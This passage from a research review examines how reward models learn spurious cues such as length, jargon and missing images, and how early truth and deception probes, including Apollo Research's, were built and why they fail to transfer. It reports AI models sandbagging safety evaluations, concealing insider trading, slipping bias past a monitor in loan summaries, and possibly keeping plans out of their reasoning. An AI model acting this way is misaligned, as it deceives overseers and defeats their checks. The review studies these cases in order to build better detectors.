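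Reinforcement learning made responses longer on all three datasets, with the average on WebGPT rising from 100 to 230 tokens. To see what had improved besides length, Singhal and colleagues compared the reward scores of responses of similar length from before and after training. Gains at similar length made up only 2% of the total gain in reward on WebGPT, against 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is based on few comparisons, since most responses after training were longer than nearly all of those before it. A WebGPT run with a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model gave 15%.

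They then threw out the reward model and used a formula in its place:

R*(y) = 1 − |length(y)/L − 1|

A response gets the top score of 1 if it is exactly L tokens long, whatever words it contains. L was 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Training on this length-only reward did about as well as training on the learned reward (last two rows of the table).

The judges in this comparison were language models, which may favour long responses, but such a bias cannot fully explain the results. When the researchers took the longest of eight responses from the starting model, it won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although these responses were longer than those from the length-only training. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty on drifting discourages repetitive padding, so the chatbot has to lengthen its responses by being more descriptive. The experiment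 shows that a developer cannot tell from a win rate whether a reward model has learned anything beyond length. The reward models may still have learned other things, and on Stack they clearly had.

The most direct fix was to balance the data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each size of length difference. On WebGPT, this removed the correlation between length and reward but cut accuracy to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On Stack, accuracy fell to 61.9%, but the chatbot trained on the balanced reward wrote much shorter responses and beat the ordinary version 57% of the time. On RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation.

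Developers have since curated their data to counter the bias towards length, sometimes too strongly. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had a language model stretch correct answers to school maths problems from about 171 words to 477. An older reward model picked the correct answer over a wrong one no more often than chance when both had ordinary lengths. It picked the correct answer much more often when that answer was long. Several of the best newer reward models had the opposite bias, picking the correct answer less often once it was long.

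### Five features and pairs rewritten twice

Length is easy to count, and a correlation with length may really reflect something that comes with it, such as detail. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, extended the question to five features and tried to change each one separately:

- length, meaning extra words without extra substance
- structure, meaning lists in place of prose
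- jargon, meaning technical terms that the question doesn't need
- sycophancy, meaning agreement with the user and praise for the question
- vagueness, meaning many broad statements in place of a few specific ones

They assembled 100 questions for each feature. For length, structure and jargon, they took questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they used research questions about language processing, where a vague answer is clearly a bad one.

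OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote an answer to each question and then rewrote it to add the feature, for example by turning prose into a list. Comparing the original with the rewrite would have repeated the mistake this experiment was meant to study. Every answer with the feature would have gone through a rewrite and no answer without it would have, so a reward model that merely favoured GPT-4o's editing would have seemed to favour lists. GPT-4o therefore rewrote the rewritten answer to take the feature out again, and the researchers compared the two rewrites. The result is close to a counterfactual pair, though one side has still had one more round of editing than the other. (For structure, the published instruction for the second rewrite is a copy of the one for sycophancy, probably a slip in preparing the appendix.)

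Let sᵢ be the score of the answer with the feature in pair i, minus the score of the answer without it. Let mᵢ be 1 if sᵢ is above zero and 0 otherwise, and let hᵢ be 1 if most of the human judges preferred the answer with the feature and 0 otherwise. For N pairs, the two measures are:

skew = (1/N) Σ mᵢ

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|

Skew is how often the reward model favours the feature, and miscalibration is how often its choice conflicts with the human majority. A good reward model would have the same skew as people, which need not be 50%, and a miscalibration of zero. Both measures are necessary because a reward model can favour a feature as often as people do but in the wrong cases. For example, if the model and people each favour it half the time and their choices are unrelated, their skews match but the miscalibration is 50%.

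Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a popular public collection of preference pairs. On average, the models' scores conflicted with the human majority's choice in 39.4% of cases. The rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but about 15% for structure. The models scored the longer answer higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. The models scored the answer with more jargon higher in 47.5% of pairs, while people preferred it in 20.9%.

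The researchers also computed each feature's correlation with being preferred, which averaged +0.36 across the five features for the reward models' choices and −0.12 for people's. These averages obscure large differences between features, since people disliked some of them and strongly liked structure.

The human judgments in these comparisons are noisy. Three people judged each pair, and the paper reports an agreement rate that counts a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as ⅔. Three people tossing coins would average 75% on this scale, while the judges reached 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. The comparison is rough because judges could also declare a tie, but it suggests that the human majority is a weak standard for these two features. A reward model that often disagrees with it may not be making many mistakes. Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, but the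 researchers judged those pairs themselves and knew what they were looking for.

To find where the reward models might have picked up their preferences, the team examined 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one of the two responses was a list, the list was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. A reward model could therefore lower its loss by giving a bonus to either feature. But people usually rejected jargon when nothing else differed. Perhaps answers with technical terms in the training data were often better for other reasons, such as their writers' expertise, and the reward models learned to reward the terms themselves. Jargon would then be a confound, but not necessarily a construction artifact.

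### Training on counterexamples

To correct reward models' preference for features such as structure and jargon, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* added training pairs in which only the rejected response had the feature. It took Skywork pairs where neither response had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and kept the label. Between 500 and 1,000 of these pairs per feature were enough to retrain a reward model, with some ordinary pairs mixed in when the feature was structure or jargon.

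Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between the reward models' skew and people's fell further, from 20.5 percentage points to 10.0. Scores on *RewardBench* (2024), a standard test of reward models, stayed about the same. The results for each feature, in percentage points, show where the gain came from:

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for the change in miscalibration |
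|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are distinguishable from zero. For structure and sycophancy, the reward models may have got slightly worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the reward models had favoured structure about as often as people did, and sycophancy less often, but the added pairs still lowered both preferences. Pairs in which a feature always loses can only lower a model's preference for it. Liu and colleagues instead add pairs labelled as ties. Later work found that suppressing one feature can make a reward model rely more on another.

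The added pairs also have a construction artifact. GPT-4o rewrote every rejected response and none of the chosen ones, so a reward model could learn to score responses lower for GPT-4o's editing. This probably didn't inflate the measured gain, because GPT-4o rewrote both responses in each test pair, but it could matter elsewhere.

### Judging pictures without the picture

For reward models that score answers to questions about images, researchers can run a partial-input baseline, as in natural language inference, by leaving out the image. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) did this with three datasets in *The Devil Is in the Details*. In VLFeedback, OpenAI's GPT-4V judged the responses. In POVID, the rejected answers were standard answers with false details inserted. In RLHF-V, people corrected a model's mistakes.

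| Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested with images | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| Trained and tested without images | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| Trained with images, tested without | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |

Reward models that were never given images scored an average of 1.2 points lower. Some of their accuracy may be legitimate, since an incoherent answer is bad whatever the picture shows. But a score of 99.5% on POVID can't be legitimate in this way, because the dataset is meant to teach reward models to check descriptions against images. Li and colleagues found that the inserted details often had nothing to do with the question. A reward model could therefore identify the rejected answer by its irrelevant details, without checking whether they were true.

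Length explains little of this. When the researchers balanced the test pairs by length, the text-only reward models lost only a little accuracy.

The reward models in the third row of the table were trained with images. They did nearly as well when the researchers removed the images, so they had been relying mostly on text. Tests on other datasets confirmed this. On average, a reward model was 91.4% accurate on the dataset it had trained on and 68.1% accurate on the other two. The one trained on POVID scored 47.8% on RLHF-V, slightly worse than guessing. On these unfamiliar datasets, the reward models were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs that a text-only version got wrong than on those it got right. Some of the pairs it got wrong may just be difficult, as with the "hard" examples of Gururangan and colleagues.

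To fix this, Li and colleagues trained a text-only reward model alongside the full one and used it to weight the examples. If ℓ is the full model's loss on a pair and ℓₜ the text-only model's loss, the pair gets the weight ℓₜ / (ℓ + ℓₜ), so pairs that require the image count for more than pairs that can be judged from the text alone. Accuracy rose from 68.1% to 78.5% on unfamiliar datasets and fell by 1.2 points on familiar ones. The gain is larger than the one from the counterexamples in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. The method also works without anyone naming the artifact, though it needs a partial input that is clearly insufficient for the task.

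*Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) found that reward models trained on only the first 40% or 50% of each response did about as well as those trained on complete responses. Readers can often tell from the first half of an answer whether it is any good, so this result doesn't necessarily mean the models relied on shallow cues.

### Preferences that people really have

A reward model is supposed to predict what people prefer. If people prefer lists and detailed answers, a reward model that scores these higher has learned its target property, and calling this a bias confuses what researchers approve of with what users want.

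The evidence on structure supports this objection. Reward models chose the structured version of the rewritten answers 89.5% of the time and people chose it about as often, so the repair reduced a preference that most people shared. The 65.5% figure from the training data does not by itself show a source of bias, because people preferred structure even more strongly when nothing else differed.

People want longer answers to some questions, and a reward model that gives every long answer a bonus has learned a crude version of that preference. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments in which two methods of removing length bias lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failures on prompts where annotators wanted the longer response. The methods had evidently removed some of the real preference along with the bias. But length has no bearing on whether a maths answer is correct,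 and in Fein and colleagues' experiment it still changed which answer the reward models picked.

The objection doesn't hold for jargon, because people mostly rejected jargon when it was the only difference. It probably doesn't hold for vagueness either, although the only human judgments about vagueness are the researchers' own.

Reinforcement learning weakens the objection further. Length may correlate with quality among the responses that annotators compared, most of which were of moderate length. But training then pushes the chatbot towards whatever scores highest, which can produce much longer responses than those. A preference for length that the reward model learned correctly from the data can still cause it to score these longer responses wrongly.

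### Annotators' taste and the making of pairs

Most of the evidence so far concerns the taste of judges who saw both responses and preferred one partly for its style. A construction artifact arises earlier, when the pairs are assembled with chosen and rejected responses from different sources. One way to distinguish the two is to imagine new pairs in which both responses come from the same source. A taste for lists would still affect the labels, but an artifact of the source would disappear.

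Preference datasets often pair responses from different sources. *DCRM* (2025), which sorts these datasets by the source of their responses, describes some in which the chosen response always comes from the "stronger" of two models. For part of the data behind *Olmo 3* (2025), an open language model, the developers took chosen responses from Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, which is about one-fiftieth the size. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) always takes the chosen response from a teacher model and compares ways of producing the rejected one. These datasets are used to train chatbots directly, without a separate reward model, but the loss function has the same form as in Bradley–Terry training. A rule based on which model wrote a response fits such labels perfectly.

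It is less clear whether reward models learn to recognize a response's source. POVID is the best evidence that they can, but it concerns images. RLCD also offers some evidence. Its two responses came from different prompts, so they probably differed in many ways besides length, which may be why balancing the lengths changed so little.

A better-documented case is the maths part of RewardBench, a test set in which a person wrote each correct solution and GPT-4 wrote the wrong one. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, point out that people skip steps that machines write out, so a reward model can pick the correct solution by its style. They built a replacement, RewardMATH, in which GPT-4 rewrote the correct solutions and a reward model has to rank each one above nine wrong ones. According to *AceMath* (2024), accuracy exceeded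 95% on the maths part of RewardBench, but most reward models scored around 30% or lower on RewardMATH.

Much of that drop comes from the test's format. A reward model that wins 95% of single comparisons would win nine independent comparisons in a row only 63% of the time. But the rankings also changed. On the new test, one of the old test's top reward models scored below the model that had ranked last on the old test.

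There is little direct evidence for ordinary chat data. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models trained on preference data from the Tulu project ranked Tulu models' responses higher than reward models trained on Skywork did. Both groups scored the same responses, so differences in quality cannot explain this, but the two datasets may reflect different tastes. Fein and colleagues measured whether scores rise or fall when a response is more typical of one language model than of others. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for particular language models. They suspect the training data are responsible, but they did not test this by retraining reward models on pairs from other sources.

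Taking both responses from one model does not necessarily solve the problem either. To get examples of a chatbot properly refusing a request, the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared refusals written by people with refusals the chatbot wrote under a system prompt that induced it to refuse, and used the chatbot's as the chosen responses. This removes the difference between human and machine writing, but as in RLCD, the two responses in a pair still come from different prompts.

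## The first truth and deception probes (2023–2025)

A reward model scores a response from its text, while a probe works from a language model's activations. Both need labelled examples, and each group that built an early probe made its examples differently.

### How researchers train a probe

A language model represents each token of a text as a list of numbers, several thousand long in most of the models discussed here. Every layer updates these lists, and the update for a token can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. In "The earth is round", only the numbers at "round" can therefore reflect the whole sentence.

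To train a linear probe, a researcher runs each labelled text through the model, picks a layer and one or more tokens, and copies the numbers found there. Call one such list h. The researcher then searches for a list of weights w and a constant b that make

p(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

close to 1 for deceptive examples and close to 0 for honest ones. Here w·h is the weighted sum of the numbers in h. The usual method, logistic regression, minimises the average of −log(probability given to the correct label), plus a penalty on large weights. The language model itself doesn't change. To score a new response, the researcher applies the probe to its tokens and usually averages the results.

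If h contains more numbers than there are training examples, infinitely many choices of weights will almost always fit the labels perfectly, whatever the labels are. The penalty selects one of them, regardless of which property the researcher had in mind.

### True and false statements

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) made a dataset of 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, which many later studies reused. For five of the topics, they built the sentences from tables, such as one of chemical elements. They wrote a true sentence from one row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and made a false one by swapping in a value from a different row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). For the sixth topic, scientific facts, they had ChatGPT write facts and their opposites, which people then checked.

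Their classifier was a small neural network, not a linear probe. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by learning which cities are in which countries. At the best of five layers, average accuracy was 71% with Meta's OPT-6.7B and 83% with Llama 2 7B. The same kind of classifier reached only 54% when it read the activations of BERT, an older language model. This control, which is somewhat like a partial-input baseline, suggests that the wording of the sentences did not reveal the labels. On 245 statements that OPT-6.7B had written, the network's accuracy was lower, reaching 64% at the best layer.

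Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the method on a larger Llama model and tested it on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these sentences were true. The ranges below cover three layers.

| Test sentences | Original | Negated | Negated, after training on some negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
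| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

For the last column, the training data also included negated sentences from the other topic and the original versions of the test sentences. The probes still did little better than guessing, even though they had been trained on both the facts and the word "not".

The way the false sentences were made suggests that the probe may have learned whether two things belong together instead of whether a sentence is true. When every false sentence comes from mixing up two rows of a table, those two labels are the same. They differ under negation: "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" is false, even though the earth and orbiting the sun belong together. A probe that ignored "not" would be right about negated facts only when it was wrong about the originals, or about 18% of the time. The actual scores lie between that and chance, so this can't be the whole explanation.

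Levinstein and Herrmann list many properties other than truth that would fit the training labels, such as "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify online". They argue that better data can rule out some but not all of these. Researchers can only use sentences whose truth is clear enough to label, and such sentences tend to be widely believed and easy to check.

They also tested a method that needs no labels, contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues had introduced in 2022. It takes pairs made of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and trains a probe to minimise

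[1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second pushes one of them towards 0. But a probe that outputs 1 for every sentence without "not" and 0 for every sentence with it has a loss of zero, whichever sentences are true. Burns and colleagues foresaw this and rescaled the activations of the two groups separately to hide the difference. The rescaling didn't work in Levinstein and Herrmann's version. At one layer, the probe's average output was 0.990 for plain sentences and 0.012 for negated ones, and its accuracy was 57%.

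Later researchers crossed truth with negation by training on true and false examples of both plain and negated sentences. *Truth is Universal* reports 94% accuracy on simple statements with a classifier developed in response to these failures.

### The same facts under opposite instructions

A model can say something false without lying, since it may be mistaken. In 2023 Zou and colleagues tried to isolate honesty instead. They took true facts from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset and put each one after an instruction to be honest, then again after an instruction to be untruthful. For each fact, they subtracted one set of activations from the other. They then found the direction along which these differences varied most and used a response's position along it as an honesty score.

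Because every fact appears once under each label, the topic, the truth of the sentence and the word "not" can no longer predict the label, but the instruction still predicts it perfectly. Since the facts were true under both instructions, the training set contained no false statements. The direction separated new examples of the two instructions with over 90% accuracy, but detecting the instruction would be enough to achieve this.

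### The Apollo Research study

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tested whether probes trained on such simple data could detect more realistic deception by Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model. They used logistic regression to train a probe on each of two main datasets. The first was nearly identical to that of Zou and colleagues, with "dishonest" in place of "untruthful". The second consisted of short role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone. Researchers dispute whether playing such a character is deception.

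For the instruction pairs, they left out the last five tokens of each statement. As Natarajan and colleagues explain, a statement cut off at "The blue whale is the..." does not show whether it will end in a truth or a falsehood, so the probe has to use what the instruction changed inside the model. Keeping the ending could also have introduced an artifact. A true statement obeys the honest instruction and violates the dishonest one, so a probe trained on full statements could have learned to detect disobedience.

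A held-out test reveals little here, as the choice of layer shows. Von Klinski and colleagues rebuilt the instruction-trained probe and found that the earliest layer with the best score on held-out instruction pairs was layer 4 of 80. A probe at such an early layer may detect little more than the wording of the prompt. They instead used layer 22, which they chose by testing on role-play data, as Apollo had done.

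Apollo's test scenarios included role-play, concealed insider trading, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation). *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) points out that the model deceived spontaneously in some of them, such as insider trading. AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. This is the best early evidence that an instruction-trained probe can detect more than its training prompts, because a probe that recognised only those prompts would not have detected deception in the insider-trading reports.

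The Apollo researchers also reported that the probe sometimes fired on completely honest responses. Natarajan and colleagues attribute this to spurious correlations and to errors in combining the scores of individual tokens. A probe can have a high AUROC and still raise such false alarms, because the AUROC measures only how well the probe separates deceptive responses from honest ones in the same scenario. It does not measure how the probe scores the stories, code and small talk that make up much of a chatbot's work.

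### False alarms on fiction and code

Levy's *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector?* (2024) tested a detector built in the style of Zou and colleagues for the small model Mistral-7B. The detector clearly separated lies the model was asked to tell from facts it was asked to state. It also flagged the ingredients the model invented for a nonexistent "Grinmoss Potion", which is a useful generalisation beyond requested lies.

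But the detector also fired on fiction and on correct answers to simple problems. It reacted strongly when the model wrote a correct program to print "do as i say" ten times, and much less when the phrase was "hello world". Its result on a subtraction problem about dollars changed when Levy replaced the dollars with imaginary "qubiots". It also tended to fire on the answer "No".

Levy guesses that the probe detected when the model was doing something other than recalling a familiar fact. This would fit the training labels. A model that is told to be honest and is partway through a well-known fact probably prepares to recall the rest, while one told to lie has to make something up.

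Adding fiction labelled as honest to the training data stopped the false alarms on fiction but not those on reasoning problems, so each kind of harmless text might need its own training examples. According to Natarajan and colleagues, Parrack and colleagues later confirmed that probes like Apollo's often flag fiction and role-play.

### The August 2026 re-test

In August 2026 a researcher outside Apollo tested whether a probe trained on one of Apollo's deception datasets would work on another. The researcher first reproduced Apollo's nine published AUROCs exactly from its released scores. The new experiment then had five small models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, read responses written by the 70-billion-parameter model from Apollo's experiment. The researcher trained the probes on role-play, insider-trading or sandbagging responses instead of the instruction pairs Apollo had used.

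On held-out responses from the same dataset, the probes' average AUROC for each model was between 0.88 and 0.91. Training on each dataset and testing on the other two gave 30 transfers across the five models, with an average AUROC of 0.468. The worst transfers were from role-play to sandbagging, where the probes gave inverted rankings on all five models, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. The other 25 averaged about 0.52, close to chance, so this one pairing pulled the overall average below 0.5.

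Probes trained on sandbagging scored 0.99 to 1.00 on held-out sandbagging responses, even in the smallest model. A follow-up by the same researcher found a possible reason in the two sources of the questions. Nearly all the honest responses answered questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and nearly all the deceptive ones answered questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. Classifying responses by question source alone gets 862 of 912 right, for an AUROC of 0.946.

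The researcher doesn't know whether the probes used this clue. The clue makes Apollo's own sandbagging score harder to interpret, because a probe that responded to dangerous subject matter would score well on these data without detecting deception.

The follow-up mainly tested a different suspicion, that the inverted rankings came from format. The role-play responses are free dialogue, while the sandbagging responses reason about a multiple-choice question inside formatting tags. Removing the tags had made little difference in early trials. The researcher then replaced each sandbagging response with the sentence "After considering the question, my answer is", followed by the answer the model had chosen. For the main test, on Llama-3.2-3B, the researcher trained one role-play probe on averages over the whole response and another on averages over only the last four tokens:

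| Tokens averaged | AUROC on the original sandbagging responses | AUROC on the replacement sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four | 0.577 | 0.385 |

On the original responses, the inversion disappeared when the probe used only the last four tokens. The same training and test responses can therefore give a strongly inverted ranking or a slightly correct one, depending on which tokens the probe uses, a choice that papers often mention only in passing.

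The replacement sentences are harder to interpret. They raised one score and lowered the other, and they removed the reasoning as well as the format, so they are far from forming a counterfactual pair with the originals. The researcher later fixed a mistake in how the code set up the training dialogues, and the pattern barely changed. But the main test covered only one model.

### Other reasons for a failed transfer

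Even a probe that learned something about deception may fail on new data, for at least three reasons that apply to the re-test.

The models may have been too small. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors, including Apollo's probe, on 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. When a prompt led the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Natarajan and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since Apollo's instruction pair gave an AUROC of only 0.518 for sandbagging by Gemma-2-9B. A model that doesn't know the right answer can hardly represent another answer as deliberately wrong. But size alone doesn't explain why the same small models did so well on held-out responses, unless artifacts such as the source of the question helped them there.

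The small models were also reading lies written by another model. They had not chosen to deceive anyone, so their activations may contain no trace of such a choice. Researchers at Anthropic describe a related hypothesis about earlier detectors, that probes learn the wrong features when trained on lies the model did not produce itself. The re-test's author proposes having each small model write its own responses and running the full set of transfers on the 70-billion-parameter model. These experiments would help separate the effect of using another model's text from the effect of model size.

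Different kinds of deception may have little in common. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, distinguish a trained reflex, such as giving wrong answers to any user named Alice, from an attempt to change what someone believes. They point out that a perfect detector of such attempts might miss the reflex.

Natarajan and colleagues offer some evidence for such differences. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B and found that the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. Probes trained with the standard pair averaged 0.689 across ten deception datasets. Another 23 pairs were mostly written for a particular kind of deception, such as bluffing or concealment, and choosing the best of these for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

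They conclude that different kinds of deception need different probes. However, they chose the best probes after seeing the test results, which inflates the gain. We would also expect the instruction to have a strong effect if the probes partly followed its wording.

None of these three explanations obviously accounts for the inverted rankings, since a probe that detects something irrelevant might be expected to score about 0.5. Chance could play a part, because the honest and deceptive sandbagging responses differ in many ways, including their subject matter. Even an arbitrary direction can separate such groups fairly well, and it may rank them in either order. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective* reports that all five linear probes it tested gave inverted rankings on at least one unfamiliar dataset. In the re-test, however, five separately trained probes all reversed the same pair of datasets,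 which makes pure chance unlikely and suggests a cause in the responses that all five models processed.

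## Whether the examples of deception are deception (2025–2026)

Every repair described so far depends on correct labels. A crossed design stops an artifact from predicting the label, but someone still has to decide which transcripts are deceptive. A person can label a photograph of a tank by looking at it, but whether an answer is deceptive depends on what the model believed and what it was trying to do, and the transcript may show neither.

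Smith and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, argued in November 2025 that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. This definition excludes models that are mistaken and models that knowingly say something false without aiming to mislead anyone. Smith and colleagues also set aside habits such as flattery, because developers can measure these from a model's behavior and train them away. A strategic deceiver might behave well whenever it suspected a test, so a detector would matter most for strategic deception.

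If this is right, removing every artifact isn't enough. The equal-loss argument assumed that the recorded label y equals the target property T(x). When the two differ, a detector can match every label without detecting deception, and a held-out test labelled by the same rule can't reveal this.

### A reflex or a strategy

Smith and colleagues adapt a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect fools predators by its shape and can't stop doing so. An opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets the door opened, with no idea of what its owner thinks. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will conclude, and would play differently if the opponent were likely to conclude something else. Smith and colleagues want examples like the poker player's bluff.

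A single transcript rarely shows whether a model is more like the dog or the poker player. If the dog keeps whining in the same way when its owner is plainly sceptical, the whining is probably a habit. Researchers can run a similar test on a language model by changing what the prompt implies about the listener's beliefs and checking whether the answer changes.

The hardest example from Smith and colleagues is a model trained to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which makes the decision. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically, which got past the monitor and still influenced the decision. It may have been planning to conceal something, or it may only have picked up a habit of writing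 harshly about some people, which Smith and colleagues think more likely because the training was so narrow. Without further experiments, labelling the example as deceptive or not deceptive would be a guess.

### Role-play

Chatbots seldom deceive anyone in their ordinary assistant persona, so researchers often put them in a story. In one prompt from the MASK benchmark, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. Only the agent knows that there has been an incident when the President arrives and asks whether the documents are still secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, adding stage directions such as "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight". MASK would label this answer dishonest because it contradicts the facts in the prompt. But an author who writes a liar's dialogue isn't lying to the reader, and the stage directions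 suggest that the model was writing fiction.

Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would be likely to receive prompts like those in MASK in real use. All except Gemma, a smaller model, found most parts of MASK much less plausible than a control set of prompts from real applications. Because this question is leading, the researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of the person who wrote each prompt. It very often guessed an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer for MASK, but rarely did so for the real prompts. These results don't prove that a model doubts a prompt is real while answering it, because it may consider this only when asked.

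The objection also applies to the insider-trading scenario, which supplied some of the best evidence for Apollo's probe. Nobody tells the model to lie, but the prompt casts it as a trading bot called Alpha, with an elaborate persona. The probe may have generalised from instructed lies to a character's lies, but perhaps not to the kind of deception that worries people.

Another test, Harm Pressure, tries to avoid fiction by using the model's own reluctance to help with weapons. The user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help build a bioweapon, and demands a single letter. If the model gives a wrong letter to a question it can otherwise answer, the researchers label this a lie. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. This is a strange way to deceive someone. It looks more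 like a model that would have refused but was also trying to follow the one-letter instruction. (The test's makers have since toned down this early version.)

The labels can also be wrong for more mundane reasons. Cooney used a model that doesn't refuse harmful questions to check the answer key for Llama-3.3-70B's Harm Pressure transcripts. The model flagged the official answer as wrong in 13% of the transcripts labelled honest and 34% of those labelled as lies, so some of the "lies" may be correct answers. MASK, by contrast, labels some deceptive responses as honest. In one example, a church's assistant admits that the staff know about a rodent problem but invents reassuring details about where the rodents are. MASK labels this honest because it checks only whether the assistant denied that the staff knew.

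### Prompts that change what a model believes

A common way to label lies is to ask the model a question in a neutral setting, ask again under pressure, and count a contradiction as a lie. This assumes that the model still believes its first answer.

To test the assumption, Smith and colleagues gave Gemini a system prompt saying that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. Gemini then said it was Qwen, which contradicts what it says without the prompt. It called itself Gemini again only after long questioning with convincing evidence, or after prompts that resembled jailbreaks. When the system prompt instead said "Pretend you are Qwen", asking Gemini to stop role-playing was enough, and the same request nearly always worked for MASK's characters. Smith and colleagues conclude that the first prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, which would make its answer honest.

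They considered whether Gemini was merely obeying its system prompt, and rejected this because the "pretend" version had a weaker effect. The weaker effect isn't decisive, since an instruction to pretend also implies that the model may stop pretending. Still, a chatbot has little evidence about its own name besides its training and its prompt, so it seems reasonable for it to believe a plausible prompt.

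For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples in settings designed to make models contradict answers they had given in neutral contexts. When GPT-5 reviewed the candidate examples with fuller information, about a quarter of the labels changed. Some of the errors came from chance. If a user's opinion makes a model's answers shift randomly both towards and away from that opinion, a rule that counts every shift towards it as sycophancy will mislabel many random changes.

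They then trained models to say whether they had lied. The AUROC reached 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data but only 0.70–0.75 on other kinds. One possible explanation they give is that a persona, such as a company's press officer, can change what the model believes. Its answers would then not be lies, and the detector would have learned to "spot a context switch". The labelling rule would have created this artifact, because it tests for lies only where the context has changed. They also suggest that some of the labelled lies were reflexes, or that the models had no access to the causes of their answers. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

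### Five ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues discuss five workarounds and find something useful in each.

One approach is to detect known falsehoods, where a model says the opposite of what it believes, whatever its purpose. These are easier to produce than strategic deception, and a deceiver will often need them, though Hopkins and colleagues point out that a model can hide a great deal without asserting anything false. The researcher still has to establish what the model believes. A model can produce falsehoods by reflex, a prompt can still change the belief, and it is unclear whether a fictional character's words count as the model's falsehoods.

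Another way to label examples is to use the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models now write out before they answer. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, there is usually little doubt about the label, and Smith and colleagues accept this method for current models. However, it creates a new artifact. If a researcher labels a transcript deceptive only when the reasoning states an intention to deceive, every positive example contains words about deceiving. Any deception the model didn't write down is labelled honest, so a detector that only recognises those words gets a perfect score.

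Deleting the reasoning before running a probe doesn't necessarily help, because the activations on the answer were computed with the reasoning in the model's context. If the researcher instead reruns the model on the shortened transcript, its activations may no longer reflect the deception. The positive examples also leave out deception that can't be read in the reasoning, which is where a detector is most needed. A more capable model might plan without words, write in a code, or realise that it should keep its plans out of the reasoning.

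Researchers can also build *model organisms*, which are models trained to show a bad behaviour so that others can test detectors on them. This produces plenty of lies, but training acts on the model's behaviour, so it may instil only a reflex. Researchers can try to implant a particular belief by training the model on invented documents that treat it as fact. This works for some beliefs and fails for others, especially implausible ones, so they still have to check whether the model holds the belief, as they would with an ordinary model. Training the model to hide the belief makes this harder to check. Smith and colleagues see most promise in beliefs that affect other behaviour, such as a secret belief about the user's gender that changes the advice a model gives.

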